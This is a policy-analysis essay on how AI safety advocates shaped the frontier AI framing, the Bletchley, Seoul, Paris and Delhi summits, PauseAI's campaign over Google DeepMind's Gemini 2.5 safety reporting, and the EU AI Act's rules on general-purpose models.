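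The phrase "frontier AI" appeared in *China Daily* in March 2018, in a report that China's science minister planned to tackle "frontier AI-related science issues". In 2019 Chinese researchers used it in articles on medicine and finance. In these sources it meant roughly "cutting-edge" and did not imply danger. OpenAI did not coin the phrase, and nothing suggests that Western researchers took it from China, since "frontier technology" had been ordinary English since at least the 1950s.

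The meaning changed in the summer of 2023:

- **6 July.** Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and many co-authors, a few of them from OpenAI, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They defined frontier AI by the severe risks its capabilities could pose to public safety.
- **10 July.** Anderljung and two colleagues published a blog post with a slightly different definition, which mentioned "dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security".
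- **26 July.** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models.
- **September.** The British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

When the government explained the new name, its definition of "frontier AI" shared twenty consecutive words with the blog post. The 6 July paper is worded differently, so officials probably took the definition from the post or from somebody who had. They had plenty of opportunity to do so, because the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had presented the paper at Downing Street. The dates also point to copying. Stilgoe was wrong about who invented the words, but he had a reasonable point about their new meaning, which company employees had helped to define.

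The Bletchley negotiators preferred a more neutral definition of frontier models, as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This is closer to the companies' wording than to the blog post's. The negotiators may have copied it, but anyone defining the frontier of a technology might start with its most advanced examples. A draft of the risk passage, which Fortune (2023) reported on 19 October, contained a warning of harm from the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI. The final text has "most significant capabilities" instead. Some of the alarm in the July definition disappeared once more countries had to agree on the wording, but the warning of catastrophe stayed in.

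People in the network had thought about how such terms sounded to outsiders. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared "frontier AI", "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and other terms to help people trying to improve government policy avoid those with unhelpful connotations for their audience. Keck and Sikkink would call this framing. "Frontier" suits this purpose because, as Nerlich observed, it can suggest both pioneering research and danger, so a minister who wants investment and a campaigner who wants regulation can both use it.

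Campaigners had less control over "safety". It was the common term at Bletchley, and von der Leyen (2023) also used it in *Remarks of President von der Leyen*. In 2025, however, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own. Some topics stayed the same, since the Bletchley governments had already singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. But "security" suggests threats from hostile people and states more than a system that causes harm by accident or escapes its developers' control. Security is not the main theme of any of the four campaign texts, so the new wording probably came from governments rather than the network. "National security" appears in the 2025 and 2026 campaign texts, but the phrase is too common to show who influenced whom.

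### A long causal chain and no victims yet

Keck and Sikkink's conditions for an effective campaign are bodily harm and a short causal chain, and both recur in later research. *New human rights issues* adds that in most successful campaigns the abuser is a state.

Extinction would be bodily harm on the largest possible scale, but it meets hardly any of the other conditions. The harm lies in the future, and many of its victims have not been born. The causal chain is long, because a company must train a far more capable system, the system must acquire aims that nobody intended or fall into the wrong hands, safeguards must fail, and people must be unable to recover. Experts dispute every step. On this theory, the campaign should have struggled to attract support.

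Campaigners shortened the causal chain by naming those responsible and quoting the companies' own words. The Future of Life Institute addressed its pause letter to "all AI labs" and chose one company's product, GPT-4, as the threshold. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the institute replied, "We agree. That point is now." In 2025 the institute noted that many leading companies had the "stated goal" of building superintelligence within a decade. This is close to accountability politics, although OpenAI's statement was more an opinion than a promise.

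The third way was to add harms that people could already see. The Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for companies to test chatbots for signs that they increase suicidal thoughts, and for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children. Unlike extinction, harms from chatbots have witnesses who can testify, such as bereaved parents. The security incidents of 2026 also involved identifiable companies and injured parties.

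The theory explains these choices well, since the campaigners against Nestlé did much the same. But naming a company shortens only the part of the chain about who is responsible. Infants had already died when campaigners accused Nestlé, whereas the extinction warning still depends on a forecast. Evidence that a chatbot harmed a teenager doesn't make that forecast more probable unless it shows something about how well companies control their systems in general.

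In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a warning about their own products, a step with no obvious parallel in the Nestlé case. Their signatures made the warning more credible, because people seldom exaggerate the dangers of what they sell, and made the executives look less like culprits and more like concerned experts. The Los Angeles Times article *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy, since a product that could end the world must be a powerful one, and the signatures alone do not settle the question.

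It is also hard to say whether the prediction of weak mobilisation failed. The superintelligence statement had more than four times as many signatures as the pause letter, but its signatures are not equivalent to those on the extinction statement, whose signatories the Center for AI Safety verified by email or personal contact. People could also sign the 2025 superintelligence statement through Eko, a petition site. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) thought that Eko checked names less closely and that its signatures counted towards the total. Hall and colleagues describe a long dispute over online petitions, which some scholars dismiss as "clicktivism" and others credit with helping movements grow quickly. They also note that celebrities can reach decision-makers more easily than many organisations can. This may be the main value of Prince Harry's signature on the 2025 statement.

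The institute's own survey suggests that many voters also want action on the distant danger. *New Poll* (2026), which surveyed 1,004 likely American voters in February 2026, found that 73 per cent wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. That gap is narrower than Keck and Sikkink's theory would suggest. But respondents chose between opposing statements that a campaign had written, and they didn't have to act on their answers. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded that the pause letter had no effect on the industry's pace. Keck and Sikkink's claim is about how effectively networks organise, so large numbers of signatures are weak evidence against it.

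### Did the wording displace present harms?

Stilgoe called the risks on the Bletchley agenda "mostly imaginary" and wanted the government to discuss people's actual hopes and fears. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI at Sheffield, said that there was no evidence of an existential threat, but that AI systems used in policing, justice, job interviews and airports had already proved inaccurate and prejudiced against people of colour. He argued that looking for risks that might never exist distracts from these problems.

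The Bletchley Declaration gives this criticism some support. Its signatories spent a paragraph on present harms, listing fairness, bias, privacy and human rights and calling all of these issues "critically important". But their agenda covered only frontier AI risk, with plans for shared safety research and policies, and the document had no comparable plan for present harms.

Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, including immediate ones such as misinformation and malicious use. His side also made some effort to join the two agendas. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a letter asking for American policies on both current and future harms. The Center for Data Innovation makes a similar argument about law. It argues that laws on frontier AI should stay focused on exceptional dangers because other statutes, such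 as those in Colorado and Illinois, can deal with discrimination by regulating how people use a system. This approach works only where such statutes exist and somebody enforces them.

The philosopher Seth Lazar answers a broader objection in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025). He accepts that speculation about AI can go wrong, and would limit it to futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and society. This is a good defence of studying future harms, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the extinction warning takes up too much of ministers' limited time.

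The critics' claim about the summit's agenda is well supported, but they have not shown that the warning drew attention away from present harms across policy as a whole. In Brussels, von der Leyen used the extinction warning to push for faster passage of a law that also covers AI in hiring and policing. A better test would be whether the money, staff and parliamentary time that governments devoted to discrimination by AI fell after May 2023 in the countries where officials adopted the new wording.

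## The AI summits as meeting place and source of promises

Campaigners can publish a warning at any time, but it takes an international summit to get ministers from dozens of countries to discuss it in the same week. Besides providing the contacts that Keck and Sikkink expect from any conference, the AI summits gave officials and companies a deadline for work they might otherwise have put off. They also produced written promises, which campaigners could later quote back to whoever had made them.

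Four summits took place between November 2023 and February 2026, at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Only the first had "safety" in its title.

### Inside and outside Bletchley Park

The British government under Rishi Sunak held the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, counted delegates from 27 governments, including the United States and China, along with the heads of the main AI companies. A few civil society groups attended by invitation.

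Those who got in made valuable contacts. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who then ran the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, attended the final closed session with Sunak, US Vice President Kamala Harris, Ursula von der Leyen and several chief executives. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023), he described digital ministers mingling with diplomats, executives, researchers and civil society representatives, many of whom had not met before. He thought these relationships were arguably as consequential as the commitments.

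Some AI safety advocates attended the summit, and others protested outside. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was a delegate, and Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, praised the quality of the discussions. Members of the protest group PauseAI stood outside the front gate with placards and asked for a temporary pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Inside, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who by then ran another AI company, told reporters that he disagreed with a pause but that the industry might have to consider one within about five years.

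Some of the invited groups were unhappy too. Vidushi Marda, a delegate based in Bangalore, asked why most of the civil society delegates came from Britain and the United States. Perrigo also quoted her complaint that the important decisions were opaque even to people in the room. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, saw "complete industry capture" of the conversation, but she welcomed the organisers' late decision to add nearer-term risks to the agenda.

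The governments did not agree to any of the enforceable limits that protesters wanted. In the Bletchley Declaration, they affirmed that the developers of powerful systems are responsible for making them safe, and promised to work together to identify and reduce the risks. Sunak also announced that AI companies would give governments early access to new models for safety testing. He gave few details and did not explain how this differed from a promise of "early or priority access" that three companies had made to Britain in June.

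Cuéllar called the testing agreement a major diplomatic achievement, but it looked weaker six months later. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed to testing before release had yet to provide access. The agreement had so little detail that it was hard to enforce, but a journalist could still check whether developers had kept it.

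### Did advocates produce the summit, or did a government invite them?

Advocates can reasonably claim to have produced the Bletchley summit. They published open letters in March and May 2023, and Sunak publicly took note of the second. Cuéllar wrote that Carnegie staff had worked with the British government behind the scenes, helped outline the idea of an AI institute, and argued for an international panel of experts and testing before release. All three featured in the summit's results. However, Carnegie had an obvious interest in claiming credit, and Cuéllar did not date the advice or cite any documents.

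The rival claim is that the government wanted prestige, so it decided to hold a summit and then chose its guests. Ministers were fairly open about their ambitions. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of its pre-summit consultations, described Britain as "an AI superpower" and reported that participants saw an opportunity for the country to take the lead. On the eve of the summit, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told industry guests at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities. The government picked Bletchley for its association with wartime codebreaking and early computers. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, saw the choice as part of an attempt to get close to the American AI industry.

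The consultations also give the advocates' claim little support. Officials named six partners, none of them an AI safety group: the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, the trade association techUK and the entrepreneurs' network Founders Forum. The 24 events included a roundtable for think tanks, but the summary doesn't name the participants, so safety groups may have been among them.

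Preparations for the summit had begun by June 2023, so the Downing Street briefing on the July paper cannot explain the decision to hold it. The briefing could still have influenced the choice of frontier AI as the theme. The open letters and the launch of ChatGPT both came before June, so either could have influenced the decision.

The prestige account explains why Britain wanted to host a summit but not why it chose safety, since a summit on AI in medicine or on economic growth could also have brought prestige. Advocates had already developed proposals on extreme risk, and some were working inside the government by the autumn. Safety was also a field Britain could plausibly lead, even though its best-known AI laboratory belonged to an American company. Most likely, the government wanted a summit and the network supplied much of the agenda. If so, the agenda depended on the host's ambitions,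 and a different host could replace it.

### Seoul turns a theme into written commitments

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024. Jackson's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists academic institutes and civil groups among the participants, alongside governments, the United Nations and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on the Seoul Declaration (text in Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). In its closing announcement, the UK government now named safety alongside two other aims, describing the summits as advancing "AI safety, innovation, and inclusivity".

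Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. The law firm Freshfields noted that China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign this one. The ministers aimed to develop shared risk thresholds, the points at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks. Their examples of such capabilities included helping somebody acquire chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. They wanted proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

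Advocates at the time wanted something firmer. Computer Weekly reported a call for international agreement on "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous. What they got was a set of thresholds that each company would write for itself. Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. In eight numbered paragraphs, the companies promised, among other things, to:

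- assess the risks of their most capable models before deployment and, where appropriate, during training (paragraph I);
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated (paragraph II);
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds (paragraph IV);
- be publicly transparent about how they carried all this out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information (paragraph VII);
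- explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing the risks (paragraph VIII).

The commitments were voluntary, and the companies could change their approach if they explained why. But each company was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the French summit.

The deadline seems to have had some effect. Google DeepMind dates the first version of its framework to 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, and the second to 4 February 2025, less than a week before the Paris summit. On 7 February, officials added more companies to the list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Google's next two versions, from September 2025 and April 2026, did not come out close to a summit, so the company also revises its framework for other reasons.

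The testing organisation METR lists twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, while the Montreal AI Ethics Institute counted 20 signatories by 2025. Some companies may have published after METR compiled its list, but the gap is large enough to suggest that several signatories missed the deadline for publishing.

### What the network lost at Paris

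France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. Ministers had said in Seoul that they would have proposals for shared thresholds by then, which gave safety advocates grounds to ask for them. The final text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI, contained no such thresholds. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that speakers emphasised AI's benefits over its risks. The new US vice president, JD Vance, said in his speech that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

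The hosts still had some interest in international rules, but they had broadened the subject until catastrophic risk was one topic among many. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) report in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that the organisers called the global governance of AI "piecemeal" on the summit's website, although they did not think a single initiative was the answer.

Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement on inclusion and sustainability. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, treats this as the moment when Britain's turn away from safety and towards American priorities became visible. The refusal alone is ambiguous, because a government could reject such a statement for saying too little about danger, and a British spokesperson did say that it failed to deal adequately with national security.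 Britain's later treatment of its own institute is better evidence for Rachovitsa's reading.

The Paris summit is a useful test of the claim that advocates produced the summits, because the host changed while the network stayed much the same. Advocates had more money than in 2023, better contacts and the experience of two earlier summits, but they still could not keep their subject at the top of the agenda. France had a domestic AI developer to promote, and Americans had elected a president who opposed regulation. Advocates' failure in Paris counts against the claim, because if they had produced the summits, the theme should have depended less on the host. It does not prove that they were weak everywhere, since no network could be expected to prevent an election result.

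Some gains survived, as companies published frameworks for the Paris deadline and the expert panel announced at Bletchley delivered its International AI Safety Report. In terms of Keck and Sikkink's levels of influence, the procedures outlasted the agenda that produced them, probably because a company or expert panel with a task and a deadline can continue after ministers move to another subject.

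India hosted the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first in a developing country, and "safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes in the official programme. Holding it in India partly addressed Marda's complaint about who gets to attend, although the African organisations that told CIVICUS about travel costs and visas would have faced both in Delhi too. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

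### Safety institutes lose the word "safety"

The most durable result of Bletchley was a new kind of government office. Sunak announced there that his Frontier AI Taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute and test advanced models. On the first day of the summit, Harris announced an American institute in a speech in London. Both institutes were meant to spare governments from having to rely on a company's own account of how dangerous its product is.

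Other governments quickly copied the form. Rachovitsa also counts institutes in Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India, all within about two years, but considers the British one alone to have ample resources. This is diffusion in the strict sense, because these governments adopted an organisational form that Britain had developed. Campaigners didn't necessarily cause it, since officials who met at the summits could have copied one another without outside pressure.

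The institutes formed an international network in 2024 to share resources and carry out joint tests. The participants at its first meeting, that November, were technical experts from each member's institute or equivalent office. *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024), from the American think tank New America, argued that civil society, academics and business leaders also needed opportunities to take part. It also warned that the coming change of administration in Washington made the network's place in American policy uncertain.

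Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Rachovitsa argues that both now deal only with security and leave out accidents and harm to society. Her evidence includes edits to the British institute's public pages that replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and removed references to unequal outcomes. The American center's parent agency also removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of scientists who work with the center.

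The UK AI Security Institute evidently did not drop its older subjects for security alone when it changed its name. In December 2025 it signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind, described in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). The planned topics include monitoring a model's reasoning, the effects of AI on people's emotional wellbeing, and its impact on the labour market, none of which is mainly about hostile attackers. However, Google DeepMind wrote this account, and it covers only planned research.

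The international network came under the same pressure. The British and American governments proposed renaming it, and at first the other members refused. The United States also stayed out of the second and third joint testing exercises, while Britain helped to lead both. The director of South Korea's institute responded to the new policies by saying, "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear". In December 2025, however, the members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Joint testing remained in place going into 2026, but the United States was an unreliable member.

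### Holding Google DeepMind to its word

The best-documented case of accountability politics to come out of the AI summits concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025, ten months after signing the Seoul commitments. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* sets out a chronology, and press reports add to it:

- On 25 March Google made the model available to the public as an "experimental" release, with no safety report.
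- On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told a reporter that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a report when the model was ready for full production. Google had by then opened the model to all its free users.
- On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not answered when asked whether the British or American institute had tested it. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British one.
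- On 16 April Google published a short report on the model, known as a model card, which did not mention outside testers.
- On 28 April it added detailed test results and a reference to "third-party external testers", but did not name them.

PauseAI responded with a protest at DeepMind's London office on 30 June. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) calls it the group's biggest yet. Volunteers also emailed their members of parliament to ask them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. When the group published the letter on 29 August, it had 60 signatures from politicians of several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now shows 63.

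The signatories accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked it to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to say for each release which government agencies and other outsiders had tested the model, and when.

The accusation was strong on paragraph VIII. Google had promised to explain how outsiders were involved, and it did not do so even when journalists asked. Google could reply that the paragraph has no deadline, but by that reasoning a company could postpone the explanation forever. The accusation was weaker on paragraph I, because companies have to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", Google said that it had done its own tests before release, and PauseAI itself claimed only that Google had violated the "spirit" of the paragraph. The text also doesn't define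 deployment, which is presumably why the signatories' first demand was for a definition.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan (2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*) that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that the British institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. The company named three of the other testers to TIME (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and said that it had given the model to the British institute only after the release on 25 March.

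The campaign's clearest result came five months after the release, when Google answered questions about the letter and supplied most of the explanation that paragraph VIII required. Google also disclosed that a government body had received the model only after the public did. This was arguably worse than the original charge, since the body could not have warned anyone before the release. Yet late access didn't clearly break the Seoul text, which never requires a company to let a government test a model first. It fits much less well with the early access that Sunak had announced at Bletchley. PauseAI relied on the Seoul text, which had numbered paragraphs and listed Google by name. No comparably precise document existed for the Bletchley promise.

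Google later met some of the signatories' demands. It published safety results for Gemini 3 Pro when it released the model in November 2025, meeting the demand for prompt reports in this instance. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted the timing on his blog, thezvi, but was disappointed that Google still did not name the outside testers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests by "specialist independent groups" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and attributes the results to "third party evaluator(s)". A month later, Isaac and Larter named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the organisations that test Google's models, including Gemini 3, but did not give the testing timelines that the signatories had also asked for.

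The letter may not have caused the faster report. Journalists and researchers had been criticising Google since April, and the company may have taken more care over a full launch than over an experimental one. The disclosures to TIME are better evidence of the campaign's effect, because Google had previously declined to give the same information.

Other companies were open to the same charge. Meta's report on its Llama 4 model was about as thin, according to Nolan, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and still had no safety report for it at the end of August. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group chose Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. That was a sensible choice for a group whose main asset was volunteers represented by British members of parliament, but the companies under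 the most pressure to keep their promises may then simply be the ones nearest to a campaign.

Miller concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and asked for regulation instead. Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, had already promised such regulation during the 2024 election campaign, saying he would require leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, according to TIME, the government had reportedly delayed its AI regulation plans to stay closer to the Trump administration.

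## Leverage: using Europe's market to reach American companies

Britain delayed its AI legislation, but the European Union already had a law. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a covered product on the European market, wherever it has its headquarters, so it reaches American developers as well as European ones. Keck and Sikkink would call this material leverage, because the pressure comes from fines and market access instead of shame. It would have to work in three steps:

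1. Advocates with little power over American developers persuade European lawmakers to impose duties on them.
2. The law binds every developer that sells in the EU. As the Brussels think tank CFG points out, few will want to miss out on the world's largest single market.
3. Each company then decides whether to adopt the European practice everywhere, keep a separate practice for Europe, or leave.

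The first two steps can succeed while the third fails. OpenAI could obey the Act in Europe and carry on as before everywhere else. In that case advocates would have protected some Europeans without changing how the company builds its models.

### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by intended purpose and put most of the duties on high-risk uses. Faroldi, who studies how the Act treats artificial general intelligence, argued in 2021 that such a law could not deal with a system that has no particular purpose. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, describe a more immediate problem. A public agency that built a service for citizens on top of ChatGPT would be legally responsible for the result, but might be unable to change the underlying model.

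Groups that worked on catastrophic risk noticed the gap early. CSER, the Cambridge centre that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, responded to the proposal by asking the Commission to consider how to identify and regulate high-risk uses of general-purpose systems. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) followed on 4 August. According to a reader's summary, *Literature note on Future of Life*, the institute wanted the law to take account of future risks and gave the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that often linked Muslims to violence.

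The Council, where the member states negotiate, made the first change. Slovenia, which chaired it in the second half of 2021, added an article on "general purpose AI systems". In *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, contributors were pleased to see legislators consider general AI for the first time. But after looking at the definition, one of them expected the new section to be no more relevant to alignment than the rules for narrow systems.

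In March 2022 the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) put general-purpose systems first among ten topics. Two months later the institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) offered a legal definition and three fully drafted articles. The articles would require developers to assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks, pass safety information to companies that built on their systems, and have an outside body assess each system before sale. The institute reported that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had suggested a version of its first recommendation, which was to cover such systems by default, but it did not claim that he got the idea from its staff.

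In that document, the institute wrote about biased output, leaked personal data and the small European firms that would otherwise have to pay to make other companies' models comply. It did not mention extinction. It also noted that the original developers were almost all large multinationals based in the United States or China. This is a good example of framing, because these arguments suited the EU, which had built the Act on product safety law and wanted to help its own small businesses.

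ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the subject famous. In 2023 members of the European Parliament proposed duties for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's included such duties, according to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. The three institutions then had to agree on a single text in closed talks known as a trilogue.

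Submissions to these talks became more specific. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023), written in July, repeated the request for outside assessment. It added requests for "know your customer" checks on businesses that use a model and a European AI Office to coordinate enforcement. To show that strict rules need not hurt an industry, it cited commercial aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008 while traffic grew. It noted that Microsoft had proposed customer checks for sensitive areas and that OpenAI favoured them, so American companies did not oppose every request.

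On 27 September The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) set out a blueprint for sorting general-purpose AI into tiers, each with its own requirements. RCG, a group that works on global catastrophic risks, wanted negotiators to define the top tier by the computing power used in training. It referred them to 2023 work by Markus Anderljung and his co-authors for help with the definition. Anderljung and his co-authors had also popularised the British government's term "frontier AI", so the same people's ideas were circulating in London and Brussels within months of each other.

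The public warnings also spread across borders. *A law for foundation models*, published on the OECD's AI website, argued for regulation and cited Ian Hogarth's article and the letters from the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety.

Groups outside AI safety also asked for these rules. Researchers led by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, along with Timnit Gebru and others known for their work on present harms, argued that the Act must not exempt general-purpose AI. More than 50 organisations and individuals joined them. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), a British research body that had published 18 recommendations on the Act in early 2022, issued another briefing in October. People who disagreed sharply about the Bletchley agenda wanted some of the same things from Brussels, which makes it harder to credit either side with the result.

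### Pressure from companies and capitals

Google (2023) did not reject an extra tier outright in its October paper on the tiered approach, but it wanted negotiators to select models by testing their capabilities rather than by computing power, number of users or training data. It would have left the details to voluntary codes, including how to assess risks, which models to cover and what protective measures to take. On 27 November, a group of technology trade associations complained in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) that the proposals for general-purpose AI had unclear and conflicting definitions and ignored the technology's complexity.

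Start-ups also lobbied. Stability AI's *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* proposed amendments to benefit models that developers release for anyone to use and adapt. By one account, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were more important. Both were trying to compete with American companies.

That account comes from *通用人工智能监管决策研究* (王, 2025), Wang Zijian's Peking University undergraduate thesis on the negotiations. Wang wanted to know why European lawmakers held out against intense lobbying by multinationals until June 2023 but gave up many of their strictest provisions by December. He used process tracing to reconstruct events from June 2022 to December 2023 in three stages, looking in each for links between lobbying and changes to the text. He also used congruence analysis to compare what rival explanations would predict with what happened. His sources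 included legislative drafts, government statements, company position papers, records of lobbying meetings and press reports.

Wang concluded that smaller European firms succeeded where the multinationals had failed. They had access through their national governments, their technical claims seemed more credible, and they shared the EU's wish for technological independence. After they became active in mid-2023, France, Germany and Italy moved towards lighter rules, and the other negotiators eventually compromised. The December agreement placed limited duties on a few "high-impact" models and, in his reading, mostly encouraged self-regulation for the rest.

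The sequence fits the explanation, but it doesn't establish that the start-ups changed their governments' minds. Paris and Berlin had their own reasons to want a national AI company, and might have resisted strict rules without any lobbying. The multinationals were also lobbying for much the same outcome, and may have contributed to the later success despite their earlier failure. Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* confirms that by 2025 people in French and German industry and government were complaining that the Act burdened small innovative companies, but these later complaints don't show what decided the 2023 talks.

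Wang also counts the move from uniform duties to tiers as a retreat, but whether it was a defeat for advocates depends partly on which advocates are meant. The Future Society and RCG had wanted tiers. Brakel and Uuk had opposed separate treatment for foundation models, because developers might then escape the heavier rules by stopping European firms from building on their models.

They did agree that the law should contain binding duties. When negotiators were considering an exemption for foundation models, the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* called it "a dangerous misstep" and described voluntary codes as "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation". The institute also appealed to European pride, warning that the United States might set the global standard instead.

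### Which requests survived

The EU adopted the Act in spring 2024, and it came into force that August. The table compares it with the main requests.

| Request | Who asked | In the final Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Address general-purpose AI | CSER, on the 2021 proposal; Future of Life Institute, March 2022 | Yes |
| Make developers inform companies that build on their models | Future of Life Institute, May 2022 | Yes |
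| Require an outside body to assess every system before sale | Future of Life Institute, May 2022; Brakel and Uuk, July 2023 | No, though the Commission can evaluate models |
| Require checks on business customers | Brakel and Uuk, July 2023 | No |
| Create an AI Office | Brakel and Uuk, July 2023; RCG, during the trilogue | Yes, but inside the Commission |
| Create stricter tiers | The Future Society, September 2023; RCG, during the trilogue | Yes |
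| Keep the strictest duties for open-source models too | RCG, during the trilogue | Yes |

Several groups often made the same request, so the requests that failed are more informative than those that succeeded. Advocates won duties that companies carry out themselves, but not a requirement that a private body approve a developer's entry to the market. Google's requests also had mixed results. Negotiators used computing power as a criterion against its advice, but left much of the detail to a voluntary code.

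Providers of general-purpose models must now prepare technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless their models are in the systemic-risk group.

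The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, a LessWrong post from spring 2025, explains one of the Commission's proposed ways to estimate the number for a transformer, the usual design for a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples

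Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and for text, the training examples are tokens, or fragments of words. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵, and its developer would have to notify the Commission. A company can calculate this before training starts, which is a large practical advantage. The post still expressed doubt that computing power was the best measure of risk, as Google had two years earlier.

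### From a voluntary code to legal powers

On 10 July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice that independent experts had drafted after consulting companies, civil society and others. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is a way for companies to show that they comply with their legal duties. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

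Advocates had better access to this stage than to the closed trilogue. The LessWrong author worried that safety researchers were leaving the Code to others. A commenter whose organisation had supported the drafting replied that many safety groups had done the same, and that respected governance researchers held almost all the chair and vice-chair posts. He was generally happy with the third draft, which listed loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among the risks that companies must consider. The author was disappointed that the draft did not mention interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but the commenter thought the techniques were not yet good enough for regulators to require.

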